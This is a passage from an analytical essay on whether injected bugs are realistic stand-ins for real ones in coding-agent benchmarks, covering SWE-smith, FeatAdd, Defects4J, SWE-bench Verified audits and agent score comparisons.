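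Size is weak evidence of realism because builders can adjust it. Yang and colleagues point out that they could make their tasks larger just by combining more bugs. Fixing two unrelated bugs in neighbouring files may take as many lines as one real fix that spans both files, but the agent can repair each bug without understanding how the files work together. Even a dataset that matches the fix sizes in SWE-bench Verified may be far from commercial software, since the bug fixes at Google were typically much larger.

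### The mix of bug types

The mix of bug types matters mainly for the level claim. Sonwane and colleagues had a language model sort bugs from all five datasets into ten types, such as logic errors, mismatched interfaces, mishandled boundary cases, and missing imports.

The SWE-smith bugs were mostly logic errors, which is unsurprising because two thirds of the dataset comes from fixed rules and from models told to break a function. The list of suggestions did not produce much variety either. Yang and colleagues checked a sample of the bugs that a model had planted on purpose, and the large majority were simple mix-ups between variables, such as assigning `b` to `a` and `a` to `b`.

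The bugs BugInstruct produced were mostly stale or inconsistent data and accidental changes to shared data, which are the kinds that Sonwane and colleagues recommended in its instructions. They told the agent to create faults that are hard to find without a debugger, and suggested shared references and global variables as ways to do it. Different instructions would probably have produced a different mix of bugs.

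FeatAdd bugs were spread more evenly across the ten types. Sonwane and colleagues describe this mix both as the most even and as similar to the mix in SWE-bench and R2E-Gym, but an even mix is not necessarily realistic. Chen and colleagues balanced the types in their training set as far as the real fixes allowed, and logic and interface errors were still the most common. A benchmark with equal numbers of every type would help with the coverage claim but give rare types too much weight for the level claim.

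The sorting may be unreliable. Among the published examples, the contrast test that failed because of an improvement is filed under accidental changes to shared data, and a mistake in combining web addresses is filed under mishandled resources. Chen and colleagues used the same labelling approach, so their results may contain similar errors.

They also measured variety within a single file, which shows whether a method keeps finding new ideas or repeats itself. Their measure is entropy:

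H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of a file's bugs that belong to type k. If all the bugs are of one type, H is 0, and if they are divided equally among four types, H is 2. After 200 attempts on each of 50 files, SWE-at-Scale had an average H of 2.06, roughly equivalent to four equally common types. A general model told to break the code averaged 1.22, equivalent to between two and three. About 88% of SWE-at-Scale's usable bugs were unique, compared with 62% of the general model's. Thousands of bugs produced by prompting alone may therefore provide much less coverage than you would expect from that many bugs.

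### Whether engineers can tell the difference

Pham and colleagues asked 11 people with Python experience to label bugs as real or synthetic. For each bug, participants saw the faulty code, a working fix, the error log and a short description written by a language model. They gave 377 answers, and 55% were correct.

| | Labelled real | Labelled synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| 193 real bugs | 125 (65%) | 68 (35%) |
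| 184 synthetic bugs | 101 (55%) | 83 (45%) |

Participants tended to answer "real" whatever they saw, which partly explains their low accuracy on synthetic bugs. They labelled 65% of real bugs and 55% of synthetic ones as real, and comparing these rates is more useful than looking at accuracy on synthetic bugs alone. The difference is small but may not be due to chance. If every answer were an independent guess, a result this good would occur about one time in 40, but the answers were not fully independent because each person gave about 34 of them.

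Chen and colleagues instead asked three software engineers to compare a synthetic bug and its issue report with a real one from SWE-bench Verified in the same context, and to choose the one they would be more likely to encounter in real development. By majority vote, the engineers chose the synthetic bug in 55.9% of cases for SWE-at-Scale and 61.2% for SWE-at-Scale+. The best result for the rewriting method was 51.8%, and bugs from models told to break the code were chosen much less often.

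A perfect imitation would score 50%, because engineers could not tell it from a real bug. A score above 50% is strange, since it means that they found the real bugs less realistic than the synthetic ones. By that standard, the rewriting method comes closest to real bugs, while SWE-at-Scale+ differs from them more because its bugs better match what engineers expect a bug to look like. The engineers may have been responding to the bug reports as much as to the faults, since real issues can be odd, specialised or badly written, while a language model writes the synthetic reports in a familiar style.

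Both studies therefore measure whether a bug is plausible to someone who reads a short account of it. They do not show that it takes the same work to repair as a real one. Comparisons of fault-injection tools had already found that faults that look real do not necessarily behave like real ones. An agent also has to search the whole project, which neither group of judges had to do.

### Improvement on real issues after training

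The best argument that these bugs have something in common with real ones is that a model trained to fix them got better at resolving real issues. Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt their tasks, then trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, on the recorded steps from 5,016 of the successful attempts. The smaller model's resolve rate rose from about 7% to 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real issues from projects that were not in its training data.

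Realism does not seem to be the main reason for the improvement. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller model on the same number of successful attempts from each of four methods. It resolved 9.2% of the real issues after training on undone changes, 8.8% after rewritten functions, 8.6% after rule-based edits, and 5.7% after bugs a model planted on purpose. The margins of error are between 1.5 and 1.8 points, so the first three are practically tied, even though undone changes are far more realistic than rule-based edits.

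Sonwane and colleagues first trained a 32-billion-parameter model on attempts at R2E-Gym and SWE-smith bugs, which raised its resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 25.0% to 49.9%. They then gave it a second round of training on about 1,200 more attempts from a single source:

| Bugs in the second round | Resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| No second round | 49.9% |
| BugInstruct | 49.9% |
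| SWE-smith | 50.5% |
| R2E-Gym | 50.7% |
| FeatAdd | 51.9% |

FeatAdd did best, but its lead over R2E-Gym amounts to six of the 500 tasks. Training on all the data together raised the rate to 54.6%. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the same second round of training on FeatAdd lowered the rate from 41.1% to 40.4%.

Pham and colleagues compared synthetic and real bugs as training data. After training on 1,000 successful attempts from each source, their model resolved 11.7% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of real issues, with synthetic bugs and 11.3% with real ones. On a second collection of real bugs, it resolved 17.7% after training on synthetic bugs and 19.6% after training on real ones. When they used all the available data, the model scored 15.3% with synthetic bugs and 13% with real ones, but there were almost four times as many synthetic bugs. Synthetic bugs seem to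 be about as useful as real ones for training, and they are much easier to produce in quantity.

### Why good training material can be a poor test

Among other things, a model learns working habits from these attempts, and it can learn them from unrealistic bugs. One such habit, reproducing a bug before fixing it, is useful whatever the bug is. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, some of the issue reports contained a failing test's code. A model trained on attempts at those tasks tried to reproduce the bug in only 127 of 500 real issues, compared with 379 for a model trained with ordinary reports.

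The choice of teacher also matters far more than the choice of bugs. Sonwane and colleagues repeated their first round of training with attempts by GPT-5 instead of Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 repaired more of the bugs, but the model trained on its attempts resolved only 31.4% of the real issues, compared with 49.9% for the model trained on Claude's. The researchers think this is because GPT-5 wrote down very little of its reasoning. By comparison, changing the bugs in the second round changed the result by two points.

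Bad tasks also do less harm in training than in a benchmark. Yang and colleagues kept only successful attempts, 36% of the total. If an issue report is too vague or a test requires something unreasonable, the teacher fails and the task usually drops out. In a benchmark, the same task counts as a failure for every agent. Difficulty also matters less in training. When Yang and colleagues trained models on progressively harder sets of bugs, the models resolved 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2% of the real issues, with no clear trend. In a benchmark, a change in difficulty alters every score.

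Finally, training a model on a type of bug makes that type a worse test of the model. Sonwane and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. After 25 rounds of training on FeatAdd bugs, their model was repairing more than half of the ones it was given, while Claude Sonnet 4 had repaired 41%. On SWE-bench Verified, with the same tools, the trained model resolved 52% of the issues and Claude resolved 67%. The FeatAdd figures are not a controlled comparison, because the model was training on that same dataset, but they would rank the trained model above Claude, the reverse of the SWE-bench Verified result.

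## How sound the real-bug benchmarks used for comparison are

Researchers judge injected bugs against collections of real ones, usually Defects4J for older tools and SWE-bench Verified for coding agents. These collections contain only a selected minority of real faults, and some of the tests that grade repairs are wrong. If an agent scores differently on injected and real bugs, the cause could lie in either set.

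### Which faults got into Defects4J

Just and colleagues built the original Defects4J collection by searching the histories of five projects for changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. They found 1,179 candidates and kept 357.

| Requirement | Candidates left | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| A developer marked the change as a bug fix | 1,179 | |
| The code and tests compile | 836 | 343 |
| A test fails because of the fault and passes after the fix | 437 | 399 |
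| The fix can be separated from other changes | 357 | 80 |

Requiring a test that exposes the fault removed the most candidates. Some rejected changes altered only configuration, documentation or tests. Others had no test that could distinguish the code before and after the change, or had one that failed for an unrelated reason, such as a random result. Defects4J therefore contains no faults that developers fixed only by changing a setting, and probably few that appear only occasionally, such as timing errors. The compilation step may also have removed fixes that added or renamed functions, because a test that calls a new function will not compile against the old code. Defects4J also excludes faults that nobody had noticed.

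The selection also changed the mix of projects. It kept 42% of the candidates in the Closure compiler, compared with 24% in Math and Lang. Closure's share rose from 27% of the candidates to 37% of the final collection, so an average over Defects4J gives Closure extra weight.

Even some of the buggy programs are artificial. When a developer's change mixed a bug fix with new features, Just and colleagues kept the features and put only the fault back. The fault is real, but that version of the program never existed. The method is much the same as the one SWE-smith uses when it undoes a past change.

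### Tests written after the bug report

A developer who receives a bug report often has no test that exposes the bug. In *Revisiting Defects4J for Fault Localization in Diverse Development Scenarios*, Rafi, Chen and colleagues compared the dates of tests, reports and fixes for 809 bugs in a later, larger version of Defects4J. Of the 1,655 tests that reveal these bugs, developers created 55% after the bug report and modified another 22% after it. In one case, a command-line parser mistook a value that began with a hyphen for a new option. No test failed when the report arrived, and the developers' patch added the test that now accompanies the bug.

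Such tests can reveal a fault's location. Rafi and colleagues took 118 bugs whose tests developers had modified, and ran the Ochiai formula on the Defects4J version and on the code from just before each bug was reported. Ochiai ranked a faulty statement first for 49 bugs in the Defects4J version but for only three in the earlier code. The number also fell, from ten to two, among 105 bugs whose tests had stayed the same, so the modified tests don't fully explain the drop. For some of these bugs, developers had changed the tests' setup code instead.

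The order of the tools also changed. Of the four formulas Rafi and colleagues compared, DStar ranked a faulty statement first for the fewest bugs in the Defects4J version (29) but for the most in the earlier code (ten). The counts for the earlier code are too small to settle which formula is best.

This may partly explain why spectrum-based tools did better on real faults than on mutants in the comparison by Pearson and colleagues, because developers had written many of the tests with the real faults in mind.

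### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task comes from a merged change that resolved a GitHub issue and altered the project's tests. Like Defects4J, SWE-bench omits bugs that developers fixed without writing a test.

Many of the tasks are unfair. In one, a user reports that a function in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, ignores its `copy` setting. The developers decided to phase out the setting, and the hidden test passes only if the code gives a warning in their exact words, which do not appear in the issue.

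OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove flawed tasks from SWE-bench. Ninety-three developers screened 1,699 tasks. Three people rated each task, and one serious objection was enough to reject it. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might fail a valid solution and 38.3% for vague descriptions. In all, the screening removed 68.3%, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest.

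GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original SWE-bench tasks but 33.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so its success rate on real issues doubled because the evaluators changed which issues they counted. Part of the increase may come from easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as you would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones.

The screening also removed most of the longer tasks. The developers estimated that 22% of the 1,699 tasks, or about 377, would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. OpenAI kept as many of these as it could, but only 45, or about one in eight, are in SWE-bench Verified. More than a third of the shorter tasks passed the screening.

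Most of the remaining tasks are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that 39% are estimated to take less than 15 minutes, and the developers' fixes for these change five lines on average. Another 52% are estimated to take between 15 minutes and an hour, with fixes that change 14 lines on average. The time estimates may be too low. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had engineers fix four of the tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

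Brand and Denain also found that nearly half of the tasks come from Django and more than 80% from five projects. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

These figures weaken the size comparisons in the previous section. SWE-smith's short, local fixes resemble those in SWE-bench Verified partly because the screening removed so many of the longer real tasks.

### Unfair tests and remembered fixes

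The screening missed many unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for one task in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the issue did not describe. One such task comes from a change to SymPy, a mathematics library, that fixed three problems. The tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

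That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even if every task outside the audit is sound. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% after examining 40 tasks that all of the top five agents had failed.

An agent working only from the issue and the code should fail most of the flawed tasks, but an agent that has memorized the published fix can pass them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, in Django, requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which is not explicitly requested in the issue. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

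Memorisation matters more as scores rise. An agent that solved every sound task and no flawed one would score about 84%. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, so further gains could easily come from remembering unstated requirements.

### Tests that accept wrong fixes

Other tests are too lenient. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks, then looked for patches that passed the original tests but behaved differently from the developers' fix on the new ones. Two of the researchers checked each difference by hand.

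In one task, a function in the plotting library seaborn fits a curve to data with missing values. The original test removes x and y from the same rows. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. The patch passed the original test but fails whenever a row is missing only its x value.

Yu and colleagues found 26 tasks with inadequate tests in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 584 agent patches that passed those tests, 92 (16%) were wrong. They also corrected the software that reads the test results, which had recorded some test names incorrectly in more than half of the tasks. Correcting both the tests and this software exposed 169 wrong patches in total.

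The extra tests lowered scores only slightly. The leading agent fell from 55% to 53.6%, which put it level with an agent that had been 0.8 points behind. Eleven of the 45 agents changed rank. The drops in score are minimum figures, since the extra tests will not have caught every wrong patch.

Human reviewers reject many more patches. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers (the developers who decide what goes into a project) reviewed 296 patches from five AI models for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Most of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

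The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that their projects had already accepted, and would have merged 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below the test score.

Maintainers rejected some patches because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, and others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so the result does not mean that half of the patches left the bug in place. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

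The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI had deliberately examined tasks that a strong model struggled with.

The study did not include injected bugs, so it does not show whether maintainers would reject repairs of such bugs as often. I expect they would reject fewer, because an agent that undoes an injected change restores code that the project had already accepted.

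### SWE-Bench Pro and the current position

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer tasks from public and private projects. It withdrew that recommendation in July. By then, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains the decision. An automated filter flagged 286 of the public tasks. AI agents then investigated them under a researcher's supervision, and this review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all the public tasks). A separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. Some tests were too strict or checked too little, and some task descriptions were incomplete or misleading.

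These figures make the 80.3% score look suspicious. An agent that solved every sound task and no broken one would score between 66% and 73%, so at least 8 to 14 points of the score must have come from broken tasks. Tests that check too little would account for some of those points. For the rest, the model presumably guessed or remembered what the tests required.

Both benchmarks are still in use. Epoch AI, a research organisation, labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but still runs 484 of the 500 tasks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have kept publishing scores with footnotes about memorisation. Ganhotra adds that OpenAI did not publish which tasks its audits found to be flawed. Anyone who wants to compare agents on only the sound tasks would therefore have to repeat much of the auditing.

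Some newer benchmarks use stricter grading. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, grades code against criteria for whether it is fit to merge. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%.

The tasks include security patches and performance work, so this is not purely a test of bug repair. But it shows that different sets of real tasks can produce different model rankings. Cognition compared six models on both versions, and SWE-2 came third on version 1.1 and last on version 2.0.

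### How a false gap can arise

Flaws in the real-bug set can push the comparison in either direction:

| Flaw | Effect on the score for real bugs | How injected bugs look in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details that the issue omits | Lowers it | Too easy |
| Tests accept incomplete fixes | Raises it | Too hard |
| Models saw the fix in training | Raises it | Too hard |
| Screening removed longer tasks | Raises it | Too hard |

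Tests for injected bugs are less likely to depend on unstated details, because they usually existed before the bug and check behaviour that the program already had. A test written alongside a real fix may call a function that the fix introduced. Agents could therefore score higher on injected bugs simply because the tests are fairer.

Suppose an agent can repair 70% of bugs, whether injected or real. It scores 70% on a set of injected bugs with sound tests, but only 0.84 × 70%, or 59%, on a set of real bugs in which 16% of the tasks are impossible to pass. An evaluator may conclude from the 11-point gap that the injected bugs are too easy, although both kinds are equally hard.

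Now suppose the agent also remembers the fixes for a fifth of the sound tasks, and the unstated requirements for half of the flawed ones. Its score on the sound tasks rises to 76%, because it passes all of the remembered ones and 70% of the rest. Its overall score on real bugs becomes 0.84 × 76% + 0.16 × 50%, or 72%. The gap has slightly reversed, although neither the bugs nor the agent's ability to repair them has changed.

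### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The injected and real bugs should come from the same projects, and from versions of similar age. Otherwise, a difference in scores may only mean that Django is easier to work on than some other project. Ideally the bugs would also be in the same parts of the code, as in Pearson and colleagues' experiment.

The issue reports for real and injected bugs also need to be comparable. Real reports vary in quality, and Brand and Denain note that some suggest a fix. Reports of injected bugs often come from a model that has seen the cause. One solution is to have the same writer produce both kinds of report from the symptoms alone. This makes the reports somewhat less realistic, so it would be worth also testing agents on the real bugs with their original reports, to measure how much the wording matters.

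Tests are harder to match. If the agent can see a failing test for real bugs, it should see one for injected bugs too, and vice versa. For grading, the evaluator could have new tests written for both sets from the required behaviour, then check that they accept several different correct fixes and reject incomplete ones. Extra tests like those in UTBoost would help only if the evaluator adds them to both sets, since adding them only to the real bugs would lower only that score.

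Exposure in training is the hardest condition to meet with public code, because a model may remember the original line that an injected bug replaced or the published fix for a real bug. Private projects avoid most of this problem. Another option is to use real bugs that appeared after the models' training ended and to plant the injected bugs in code written after that point.

A comparison of scores on injected and real bugs must also keep the agent's tools and budget the same. Brand and Denain report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with custom tools. If the scores on injected and real bugs came from different setups, an eight-point difference between them could be due to the setups alone.

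Even a carefully matched comparison covers only real bugs that someone noticed, reported and fixed. It also needs a second set of real bugs to show how much scores and rankings vary without any injected faults. The repair tools that Ouyang and colleagues tested, for example, ranked differently on older and newer real bugs. If agents' rankings change as much between two sets of real bugs as between real and injected bugs, the change on injected bugs is not good evidence that those bugs are unrealistic.

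## Whether injected bugs are easier or harder for coding agents to repair

Coding agents repair some sets of injected bugs more often than real ones, and other sets much less often. The result depends on how the builder made the bugs, what the agent could see, and which real tasks the researchers chose for comparison. It also depends on the agent, so no single correction can turn a score on injected bugs into a success rate on real ones.

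### Three models on five sets of bugs

Sonwane and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 65.9% of the tasks in SWE-smith, 54.6% of the bugs an agent had planted on purpose (BugInstruct) and 41.4% of the bugs an agent had caused while adding a feature (FeatAdd). With the same tools, Claude resolved 66.9% of the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified, only one point more than SWE-smith. The paper's own figure for SWE-bench Verified, 70.8%, comes from a different set of tools, so comparing it with the other three exaggerates the gap between real and synthetic bugs.

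The table gives the rates for three models with the same tools.

| Bugs | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real issues) | 66.9% | 65.7% | 29.3% |
| R2E-Gym (reversed human changes) | 63.5% | 68.7% | 32.8% |
| SWE-smith | 65.9% | 77.5% | 29.4% |
| BugInstruct | 54.6% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
| FeatAdd | 41.4% | 53.4% | 18.5% |

Claude and GPT-4o repaired SWE-smith bugs at almost the same rate as real issues, but GPT-5's rate was 12 points higher on SWE-smith. BugInstruct bugs were much harder than real issues for Claude and GPT-4o but slightly easier for GPT-5. The hardest synthetic set also varied by model, since GPT-4o did worse on BugInstruct than on FeatAdd.

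GPT-4o scores lowest on every set, by more than 20 points. Claude leads GPT-5 by 1.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, but that is only about six of the 500 tasks and could easily be chance. GPT-5 leads Claude on the other four sets, by 5 to 13 points. Someone who tested the models only on synthetic bugs would conclude that GPT-5 was clearly better at repair, although the two are about level on real issues.

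Claude Sonnet 4 made the BugInstruct and FeatAdd bugs, which might have put it at a disadvantage if it has trouble seeing its own mistakes. But GPT-5 leads it by 12 to 13 points on those sets, about the same as on SWE-smith. A more serious problem is that the bugs come from different projects than SWE-bench's. SWE-smith excludes all 12 projects in SWE-bench, and BugInstruct and FeatAdd use SWE-smith's projects, so part of any difference in difficulty may come from the projects rather than the bugs.

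### Four agents on bugs in the same files

Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by planting their bugs in the files that the SWE-bench Verified fixes had changed. Each method started from the corrected file and had up to five attempts to make a previously passing test fail. They discarded trivial breakages, such as replacing a function's code with an empty placeholder. Four agents, all built on lightweight models, attempted the tasks with the same tools. The scores are averages over three runs.

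| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 91.8% | 69.6% | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSWE | 54.4% | 24.3% | 63.4% | 58.7% |
| Planted by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.9% | 35.8% | 57.8% | 64.0% |
| Planted by GPT-5.4-mini | 75.2% | 56.0% | 59.1% | 66.8% |
| Planted by Qwen3.5-9B | 77.8% | 40.2% | 51.6% | 64.9% |
| Rewritten by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.8% | 25.1% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
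| Rewritten by GPT-5.4-mini | 60.7% | 31.9% | 45.2% | 55.9% |
| Rewritten by Qwen3.5-9B | 70.9% | 38.5% | 48.4% | 72.8% |
| FeatAdd | 58.6% | 37.9% | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| SWE-at-Scale | 48.5% | 31.7% | 42.2% | 44.4% |
| SWE-at-Scale+ | 33.2% | 16.8% | 35.3% | 37.0% |

All 36 scores on synthetic bugs are 12 to 60 points lower than the same agent's score on SWE-bench Verified. Because the synthetic and real bugs are in the same files, this is the clearest evidence that injected bugs can be harder to repair than real ones.

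The real tasks had an advantage, though, because they had passed the screening that doubled GPT-4o's score. The synthetic tasks had no comparable screening, so you would expect a large drop even if the bugs were equally hard. The scores above 90% are also suspicious. OpenAI's audit implied that an agent that solved only the sound tasks would score about 84%, so three of these agents must have guessed or remembered some requirements that the issues left out.

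Whether synthetic scores are too high or too low can depend on the benchmark they are compared with. DeepSWE consists of 113 long tasks that experts wrote from scratch, so there are no published fixes for a model to have memorized. Chen and colleagues list it as a real-world set, although its tasks did not arise in ordinary development. All four agents scored 31 to 45 points lower on it than on SWE-bench Verified. Compared with DeepSWE, 20 of the 36 synthetic scores are too high instead of too low.

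The rows also differ in size. Chen and colleagues' success rates at producing usable bugs imply about 363 tasks for SWE-at-Scale and 470 for SWE-at-Scale+. The FeatAdd percentages match 17, 11, 18 and 18 out of 29, so that row probably has only 29 tasks. Each task would then account for more than three percentage points, and DeepSeek would trail the two leaders by one task. The row is too small to show whether FeatAdd bugs are harder or easier than those in the other rows.

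### The order of the four agents

GPT-5.4-mini comes last in every row, as it does on SWE-bench Verified, where it trails by 22 points. The other three rank Qwen, GLM, DeepSeek on SWE-bench Verified, but DeepSeek comes first in six of the nine synthetic rows, often by a wide margin. It repaired 80% of the bugs it had planted, compared with GLM's 58%, although GLM was two points ahead on SWE-bench Verified.

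DeepSeek and GLM nearly tied on real issues, but DeepSeek did much better on injected bugs. Claude and GPT-5 also went from a near tie to a large gap. SWE-bench Verified may have become too easy to separate good agents, in which case the injected bugs reveal a real difference, or DeepSeek may happen to suit these particular bugs. The DeepSWE results slightly favour the second explanation, because GLM beat DeepSeek by nine points, but that gap is only about ten tasks.

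The agents rank in the same order in the SWE-at-Scale+ row as on SWE-bench Verified, but this is weak evidence that the two benchmarks agree. With GPT-5.4-mini in last place, the other three agents can finish in only six orders, so a random order would match one time in six. Those three are also within four points of each other in the SWE-at-Scale+ row.

An agent may also be better at repairing bugs it planted itself. GPT-5.4-mini repaired 56% of its own planted bugs, but 36% and 40% of those that other models had planted in the same way. The other three agents did about as well on its bugs as on the rest, so its bugs were not easier in general. Perhaps a model that plants a bug on purpose chooses a kind that it would also check for. There was no such advantage with rewritten functions, where the model had been trying to write correct code. Chen and colleagues made sure that no agent worked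 from an issue report it had written, but a benchmark builder should also avoid testing agents on bugs they planted.

### Models trained for one kind of repair

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger reversal. The study tested seven public models, which their developers had trained on recorded attempts to resolve issues, on 359 injected bugs in Django, the source of nearly half of SWE-bench Verified. Most of the bugs were failed attempts by Qwen models to write a method, and the others came from shuffling the words and symbols inside a method. The model saw the file and the error output, and had one attempt to write the corrected method, with no tools.

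The table compares each trained model with the model its developers started from, in percentage points.

| Trained model | Change on SWE-bench Verified | Change on injected bugs |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | −7.2 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | −5.6 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | −33.4 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | −6.7 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +4.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | −2.8 |
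| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −16.2 |

DeepSWE-Preview is a model and is unrelated to the DeepSWE tasks. Six of the seven models got much better at real issues and worse at injected bugs. The results for the two SWE-agent-LM models are especially odd, because Yang and colleagues had trained them on injected bugs from SWE-smith.

Much of this reversal comes from how the models are tested, not from the bugs. On SWE-bench the models work as agents, while the Django test asks for a single answer in a fixed format. Across Shibaev and colleagues' three Django tasks, 47% of the cases that a model failed only after training were formatting or parsing errors. Some models wrapped their answers in the commands they would have used as agents.

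In a related experiment, Shibaev and colleagues asked models to write a missing Django method, both with and without agent tools. With tools and a limit of ten steps, SWE-agent-LM-32B succeeded 39.6% of the time and its untrained counterpart 8.6%. Without tools, they succeeded 66.6% and 64.1% of the time, so the lead shrank from 31 points to 2.5 on the same tasks. A comparison between injected and real bugs therefore tests the ranking claim only if the agents work in the same way on both.

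### What makes an injected bug easy

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on SWE-smith show how much the injection method matters. Yang and colleagues gave the model 1,000 bugs from each of four methods.

| Method | Bugs repaired |
|---|---|
| Tell a model to break a function | 80.2% |
| Edit by a fixed rule | 74.5% |
| Undo a past change | 55.7% |
| Have a model rewrite a function it cannot see | 50.7% |

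The same model with the same agent software resolved 58.2% of the real issues in SWE-bench Verified. It scored 16 to 22 points higher on bugs from the two methods that make small, deliberate changes, and slightly lower on bugs from the other two. Its score on reversed human changes was closest to its score on real issues, but the match may be partly luck, since the projects differ and SWE-smith leaves the failing tests where an agent can find and run them.

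Small changes are easier to repair partly because the agent has less to work out. When someone replaces `<` with `>`, the surrounding code still shows what the programmer intended, and the fix is one character. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in code review, where models missed mutants less often than bugs written by other models.

The wording of the report has a large effect too. Yang and colleagues took 600 bugs from undone changes and gave Claude each one with four different descriptions:

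| What the agent read | Bugs repaired |
|---|---|
| A fixed template | 259 (43%) |
| The original text from the project | 319 (53%) |
| A report written by a model | 328 (55%) |
| The code and output of a failing test | 390 (65%) |

The bugs are identical, so the 22-point range comes entirely from the descriptions. A benchmark builder could make a set look easier or harder than real bugs by changing only the descriptions. Agents did almost equally well with the original text, so the model-written reports gave them little extra help on average.

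A report that identifies the faulty line would help much more. *Rethinking Automated Program Repair* (Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2026) tested two repair tools, both using the same language model, on 640 bugs from a programming contest site. The bugs are real faults from contestants' rejected answers, each paired with the same person's accepted answer. The tools are simpler than agents and follow a set procedure.

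| Tool | Faulty lines marked | Faulty block marked | Nothing marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeCorrector | 295 | 179 | 112 |
| ChatRepair | 292 | 237 | 205 |

The tools are practically tied when the faulty lines are marked, but ChatRepair repairs almost twice as many bugs when nothing is marked. A benchmark whose reports reveal where the bug is could therefore fail to show a large difference between two agents, even if all its bugs were real.

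### What makes an injected bug hard

FeatAdd bugs are hard because there is a lot of new code to read. The average FeatAdd change adds or edits about 200 lines of program code, plus documentation, compared with nine lines in SWE-smith. The new feature has also never existed in public, so a model cannot have memorized what it should look like, whereas the original function in SWE-smith is usually in a public repository.

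Tasks that are hard because the bug report is vague are less useful for measuring repair ability. One FeatAdd report for Pydantic says that some examples in the documentation fail, possibly because of imports, but it doesn't identify a failing example or give an error message. It includes a short script, but says the script should normally work. An agent that fails this task may still be good at repairing bugs. The same is true of an agent that fails a task because the test is out of date, as in the FeatAdd task that asks the agent to remove a working new category from Faker.

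Sonwane et al. and Chen et al. both present low scores as a strength of their bugs. Difficulty is useful when agents are close to solving everything, but it is not evidence of realism. Anyone can make a very hard task by changing an undocumented constant deep in a scientific program and reporting only that the results look wrong. Agents would score close to zero, but that score would not indicate how likely they are to fix a bug from an ordinary report.

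A low score also doesn't show whether the tasks are hard or impossible. SWE-at-Scale+ has the lowest scores, but the engineers who found its bugs plausible did not try to repair them. It would help to run several strong agents on each task many times, then give the tasks that none of them solved to an engineer who has only the information the agents had. If the engineer cannot work out the correct behaviour, the task should be removed from the benchmark.

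Builders can also set the difficulty by choosing which bugs to keep. Yang and colleagues trained a model on developers' ratings of SWE-bench tasks and used it to sort SWE-smith tasks into three levels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 58.6% of the easy tasks, 41.0% of the medium and 17.0% of the hard. The model's ratings are a poor way to match injected bugs to real ones. On a scale from 1 (easy) to 9 (hard), every type of SWE-smith bug had an average rating above SWE-bench's 5.01, including the type that Claude repaired 80% of the time.

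### Bugs that spread over several places

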